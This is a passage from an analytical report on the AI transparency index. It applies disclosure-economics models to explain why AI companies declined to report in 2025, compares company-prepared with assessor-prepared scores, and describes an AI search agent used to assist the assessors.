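In 2026, several companies called for outside audits or more disclosure across the industry. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five of them. Their findings make an odd match with the companies' records in the Index:

| Company | Position on audits and transparency | Report in 2024 | Report in 2025 |
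|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The most extensive transparency proposals, and detailed rules to keep assessors independent | Yes | No; responded to its scores |
| OpenAI | Every state law should require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Annual audits, at first on whether a company followed its own process | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Annual transparency reports, and outside testing as part of a licensing scheme | Yes | No; declined |
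| Meta | No mention of external audits and little on transparency reports | Yes | Yes |

Meta wrote a report both times even though it said the least in favour of outside scrutiny, while Anthropic, which proposed the most, did not write one in 2025. Most of the statements date from 2026, after the latest edition of the Index, so some companies may have changed their minds after that edition. Microsoft made its statement in 2023, took part in the Index in 2024 and declined in 2025.

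A company can sincerely support a legal requirement and still decline a voluntary request. If a law makes every developer publish its energy use, none is put at a disadvantage to a more secretive competitor. A company that volunteers the figure alone risks that disadvantage and gains at most one point on the Index. The proposals that Pielemeier and colleagues describe also deal mainly with severe risks and the safety of new models, while much of the Index concerns data, labour and resources. A company's support for audits is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will answer the Index's next invitation.

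## What a refusal tells an outsider

When a company sends the Index no report, outsiders rarely learn why and have to draw conclusions from its silence. Economists have studied this problem for more than 40 years, mainly in cases where sellers know more than their customers or managers know more than investors.

### Why silence should look bad

In *Good news and bad news*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who can withhold information about a product, and found that buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result that year.

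Economists call the process behind this result unravelling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the steps. The company with the best news discloses it. The audience then knows that no silent company has the best news, so the company with the second-best news gains by disclosing too, and the same reasoning applies to each next company in turn.

Suppose a report would reveal a company's openness as a score from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and each company wants outsiders to think its score is as high as possible. If no company reports, outsiders assume each one scores 50, the average. Companies above 50 then gain by reporting. The remaining companies average 25, so those above 25 report too, then those above 12.5, and so on until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to report.

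This requires reporting to be free, which it isn't. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if disclosure has a fixed cost, a manager discloses only news above a certain threshold, and a higher cost raises the threshold (summarised in Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). Zhu's teaching slides on Verrecchia's model, *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015), describe the manager as weighing how the news would affect the market price.

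In the example, let reporting cost a company as much as losing c points. A company exactly at the threshold t does equally well either way. If it reports, it gets t − c. If it stays silent, outsiders assume the average of all companies below the threshold, t/2. So:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

If disclosing has a drawback worth 10 points, companies scoring below 20 stay silent, and outsiders assume they score 10. For an AI developer, the drawback could be staff time, a competitor's gain or the risk of a lawsuit.

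### Companies that cannot report

Unravelling also requires outsiders to know that every company has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors can't tell which managers have no information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one of them.

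In a transparency assessment, a company that lacks the capacity to finish a report in time looks the same to an outsider as one that could finish it but expects a poor result.

To see how much this hides low scores, suppose a share p of companies lack the capacity to report, whatever their scores would be. Reporting costs the others nothing, and they report only if their score is above a threshold, written as a fraction s of 100.

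The silent companies then come in two groups. A share p of all companies cannot report, and their scores average 1/2. A further share (1 − p)s could report but would score below s, and their scores average s/2. The average for all silent companies is:

[p × 1/2 + (1 − p)s × s/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)s]

Outsiders assume this average for any silent company. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by reporting or staying silent, so the average must equal s. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives:

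(1 − p)s² + 2ps − p = 0

The positive solution is:

s = (√p − p) ÷ (1 − p) = √p ÷ (1 + √p)

The second form follows because √p − p = √p(1 − √p) and 1 − p = (1 − √p)(1 + √p). On the original scale, the threshold is **100·√p/(1 + √p)**.

The share of all companies that stay silent is p + (1 − p)s. Substituting the solution for s gives p + √p(1 − √p), which simplifies to √p. The share of silent companies that lack capacity is therefore p ÷ √p, which is also √p.

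If 25% of companies cannot report, the threshold for reporting is a score of 33. Out of 100 companies, 25 cannot report, another 25 could but stay silent because they would score below 33, and 50 report. Half of the silent companies are therefore hiding a poor result.

| Companies that truly lack capacity | Threshold for reporting | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies hiding a poor result |
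|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 49% | 41 | 70% | 30% |

Even when only 1% of companies lack the capacity for an assessment, another 9% can decline too, because outsiders can't tell the two groups apart. This hurts the companies that lack capacity. If they make up 25% of all companies, their reports would have averaged 50, but outsiders assume 33. A company that really is too busy would therefore benefit from proving it. Just saying so doesn't help much, because a company with something to hide can say the same.

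Adding a reporting cost of 10 points to the 25% case raises the threshold from 33 to 44, so 58% of companies stay silent. Of those, 43% lack capacity. Some of the others have fairly ordinary results that aren't worth the cost of publishing, so "hiding" is too strong a word for them.

Silent companies have less cover when outsiders can find out which of them had the capacity to report. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that the threshold for disclosure falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information. His model involves investors bidding for the firm, but a simpler version works in the example. Suppose outsiders have an even chance of discovering whether a silent company could have reported. With p at 25% and no reporting cost, the threshold falls from 33 to 23, because a company that chooses silence now risks outsiders learning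 that it had a choice.

Outsiders have reason to treat some refusals as more informative than others. Microsoft wrote a report in 2024 and scored close to the average, so it evidently had the capacity then. Its refusal in 2025 is therefore harder to explain by a lack of capacity than the silence of Zhipu AI, which had never written a report. Still, the 2024 report does not prove that Microsoft had the capacity in 2025, because a year had passed and most of the questions were new.

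### How well the model fits AI companies

The share of silent companies equals √p, so the participation rate alone is enough to estimate p. In 2024, 5 of 19 companies (26%) sent no report, which implies that about 7% lacked capacity. In 2025, 16 of 23 (70%) sent none, which implies that about 48% did.

A sevenfold rise in one year is hard to believe, even with a new questionnaire and an EU deadline. The scores don't fit the model well either. With 70% of companies silent, the threshold would be 41, but Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all wrote reports and scored 41 or less. Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for AI companies, so its formulas are more useful for understanding the problem than for measuring it.

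In the model, a company's capacity is unrelated to how open it is. In practice, companies that care little about transparency are probably more likely to lack capacity. If so, even companies that lack capacity would tend to have low scores, and outsiders should judge silence more harshly than the example suggests.

It also treats a report as all or nothing. A real company can submit one and leave out the awkward parts, as Google did for 30 indicators. This should make reporting more attractive to companies with something to hide, and may be why several low-scoring companies took part.

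Another assumption is that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's post, silence can be the safest choice for companies that don't know what their audience wants. AI developers have a mixed audience. A detailed list of data sources might reassure a business customer but also help a competitor and give an author grounds to sue. A developer's silence therefore needn't mean that its answers are bad.

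A company can be open and still score low if some indicators don't fit its business. According to Bommasani and colleagues, several companies asked in 2024 to have some indicators marked "not applicable" because of their business model, but the scoring allowed only one point or zero for each. A company might decline to take part because it expects the questions to fit it poorly.

Outsiders also have to notice a refusal and react to it. In Milgrom's model, the buyer knows that the salesman is holding something back, but most chatbot users have never heard of the Index and don't know which companies declined. If few customers react, a company loses little by refusing, and even a small reporting cost can deter it from taking part.

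In the model, a company that doesn't report reveals nothing. The most important difference with the Index is that its researchers can search the company's public documents and publish a score anyway, as they did for six companies in 2025.

### The gap between the two kinds of report

The seven company-prepared reports in 2025 scored 95, 72, 66, 41, 39, 35 and 31, averaging 54.1. The six assessor-prepared reports scored 46, 32, 26, 18, 14 and 14, averaging 25.0. Pairing each company that prepared its own report with each one that didn't gives 42 pairs, and the company that prepared its own scored higher in 37 of them.

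IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for much of the 29-point gap. The other four companies that wrote reports averaged 36.5, only 11.5 points above the six that didn't.

When a company refuses to write a report, a low assessor-prepared score has two main explanations. Writing a report may disclose private information, so the low score would partly reflect the missing report. Or open companies may be the ones that choose to write reports, in which case the score describes the company fairly well.

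Wan and colleagues consider the release of private information the main explanation. On 59% of the upstream indicators (data, computing and other resources), 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. That is 33 of the 100 indicators, although IBM was the only company to earn a point on six of them. Companies are unlikely to have already published the information that some indicators ask for, such as an organisational chart.

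Wan and colleagues also compare the two groups' scores in each part of the Index. The averages below are approximate, worked out from their ratios and the overall averages:

| Indicators | Wrote a report | Did not | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (34) | 14.1 | 3.5 | 25% |
| Model (30) | 17.2 | 9.8 | 57% |
| Downstream (36) | 23.0 | 11.7 | 51% |

The ratio is most lopsided for upstream indicators, as expected if reports disclose information that outsiders cannot find. But the gap in points is slightly larger for downstream indicators, and many of those concern policies that companies publish for their users, so private information is a less obvious explanation there.

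To test the second explanation, Wan and colleagues picked six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public:

- the code for training and running the model;
- the model's weights;
- a log of changes;
- the terms of use;
- the intermediate text that the model produces before its answer;
- guidance on responsible use.

A report can't reveal anything new here, so the gap between 4.6 points for companies that wrote reports and 3.5 for the others should come from differences between the companies themselves.

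Differences between companies could explain 13 points of the 29-point gap or nearly all of it, depending on how one extends the result from these six indicators to the other 94. The companies without reports earned 76% as many points on the six as the others did. If the same ratio held across the Index, they would have averaged 41 points instead of 25, which accounts for 13 points of the gap. But all 13 companies earned the points for the terms of use and the change log, so only four of the indicators can separate the groups. On those four, the companies with reports averaged 2.6 points (65%) and those without averaged 1.5 (38%). A difference that large across all 100 indicators would explain nearly the whole gap. Four indicators are too few to determine which estimate is closer.

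For 2024, Bommasani and colleagues recorded which answers were new. The new information, on 16.6 indicators per company, added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44. If reports added as much in 2025, they would account for about half of the gap. This estimate is rough because the indicators have changed since 2024, but the true share is unlikely to be close to zero or 100%.

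The effect also varied widely between companies. OpenAI's only new disclosure in 2024 was that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text, whereas AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half their points by disclosing new information.

Companies had not always been deliberately withholding the information they newly disclosed. More new answers concerned data workers than any other subject, mostly because several companies clarified that they didn't use any. Aleph Alpha explained that it directly employed all its data workers in Germany, under German labour law. Without these answers, an outsider might have suspected something worse. Six companies also disclosed figures for training computation for the first time, and four did so for energy.

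The response period contributed to the gap in 2025, but less than the reports did. Wan and colleagues give an average gain of 9.71 points, which probably covers only the seven companies that wrote reports. A total gain of 68 points across seven companies gives that average, but no whole-number total across all 13 does (126 ÷ 13 is 9.69 and 127 ÷ 13 is 9.77). If so, the seven companies' first scores averaged 44.4, already 19 points above the final average of the other six. Some of the gain came from companies correcting and clarifying earlier answers, and from a few changes the researchers made to keep the scoring consistent, rather than from new facts.

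The choice of model may widen the gap too. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a company that selects its own flagship could pick its most transparent model. A company that stays out gives up that choice. In 2024 Mistral chose Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and scored 55. In 2025 the Index covered Mistral's closed model, Medium 3, and the company scored 18. Some of that drop probably reflects the different model rather than the missing report.

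### Scoring a company without its help

For the six assessor-prepared reports, the researchers searched only official sources and left out press reports that the companies might not have confirmed. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searches on Alibaba and DeepSeek.

An AI agent ran the same search in parallel. The researchers built it on Anthropic's Claude 4, the same model they were assessing for Anthropic. For each indicator, the agent received the definition, the scoring criteria and a sample answer. It could run up to ten web searches, restricted to the company's own sites, and extract text from PDFs. It then returned a proposed score, its evidence and reasoning, and a list of what was missing. The researchers checked the evidence and added what was relevant to their reports, but they decided every published score themselves.

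They also recorded, for each indicator, whether the agent or the human team had found more:

| Indicators | Team found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All | 8.0 | 13.0 |

These numbers of indicators are averages per company. The agent led for five of the six companies and tied with the team on Alibaba, at 16 indicators each. Its biggest lead was on Mistral, where it found more on 17 indicators and the team found more on six.

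This pattern fits the agent's strength at finding scattered facts and its weakness at close reading. The team mostly overlooked things, while the agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so an expert had to check its findings.

The most useful result for an outsider is that the agent added information on an average of 13 of 100 indicators per company after the human team had spent weeks searching. Not every addition earned a point, but a score based on human searching alone could easily be several points too low. The comparison can't show what both the team and the agent missed, but the researchers could measure that by running the agent on companies that did write reports and checking its findings against the companies' own answers.

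Better searching can find only information that is already public. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the 34 upstream points, and an outsider can't tell how much upstream information either company would have disclosed if it had written a report. Writing a report doesn't guarantee disclosure, though, since OpenAI wrote its own and still earned at most three upstream points, the same upper bound as Anthropic and xAI.

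Companies can also understate how transparent they are. In 2023, the researchers sometimes found a satisfactory answer in a company's documents that the company had not thought would qualify. Under the 2024 method, Bommasani and colleagues gave no point for information a company left out of its report. A report prepared by assessors can therefore occasionally include something that one prepared by the company would have missed.

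### Does scoring refusers encourage participation?

If assessors score companies that decline, they can no longer avoid a public result by staying silent. In theory this should encourage companies to report, especially if they expect the assessors to miss a lot. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds that public information can lead a manager to disclose more, although people commonly assume it makes disclosure less necessary. The paper's model concerns managers and share traders, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

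Better AI agents could make scores fairer but also give companies less reason to write their own reports, because assessors would find more without them. Suppose that assessors find half of what a company's report would reveal, and that readers take the resulting score at face value. A company whose report would score x gets x/2 without writing one, so the report gains it the other x/2. If companies consider a report worth the effort only when it gains them more than 10 points, only those that would score above 20 have a reason to write one. If assessors find three-quarters instead, a report gains the company only x/4, and the threshold rises to 40.

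Anthropic sent no report, yet it outscored Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all did. Its score fell five points from 2024, while the scores of the seven companies that wrote reports in both years fell by a median of six. Anthropic might have scored higher with a report, but an outsider comparing the two years would see no sign that leaving it out had hurt the company.

Anthropic did a lot of work during the response period to get this score. A company that ignores the researchers may do worse. Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, which have no recorded response to their scores, averaged 18, though this may also be because they are less open.

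Participation fell in 2025, when the researchers began to score some of the companies that refused, so the figures don't support scoring as a way to get more reports. But too much else changed between the editions to conclude that scoring caused the fall, and companies may not have known when they replied that they could be scored after refusing.

Only some of the companies that decline are scored anyway. The ten left unscored in 2025 avoided both the work and a place in the ranking. Scoring every company that declines would prevent this, and announcing the policy in the invitation would let companies consider it before they answer.

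In the 2025 ranking, which places both kinds of report on the same scale, a zero can mean either that the company refused to answer or that nobody found an answer. The researchers could also make a report more valuable by showing these separately, so that readers could see how much of a low score is uncertain. This would also give a company with good answers a reason to supply them, since only the company can provide the information needed to earn a point for an item marked "not found".
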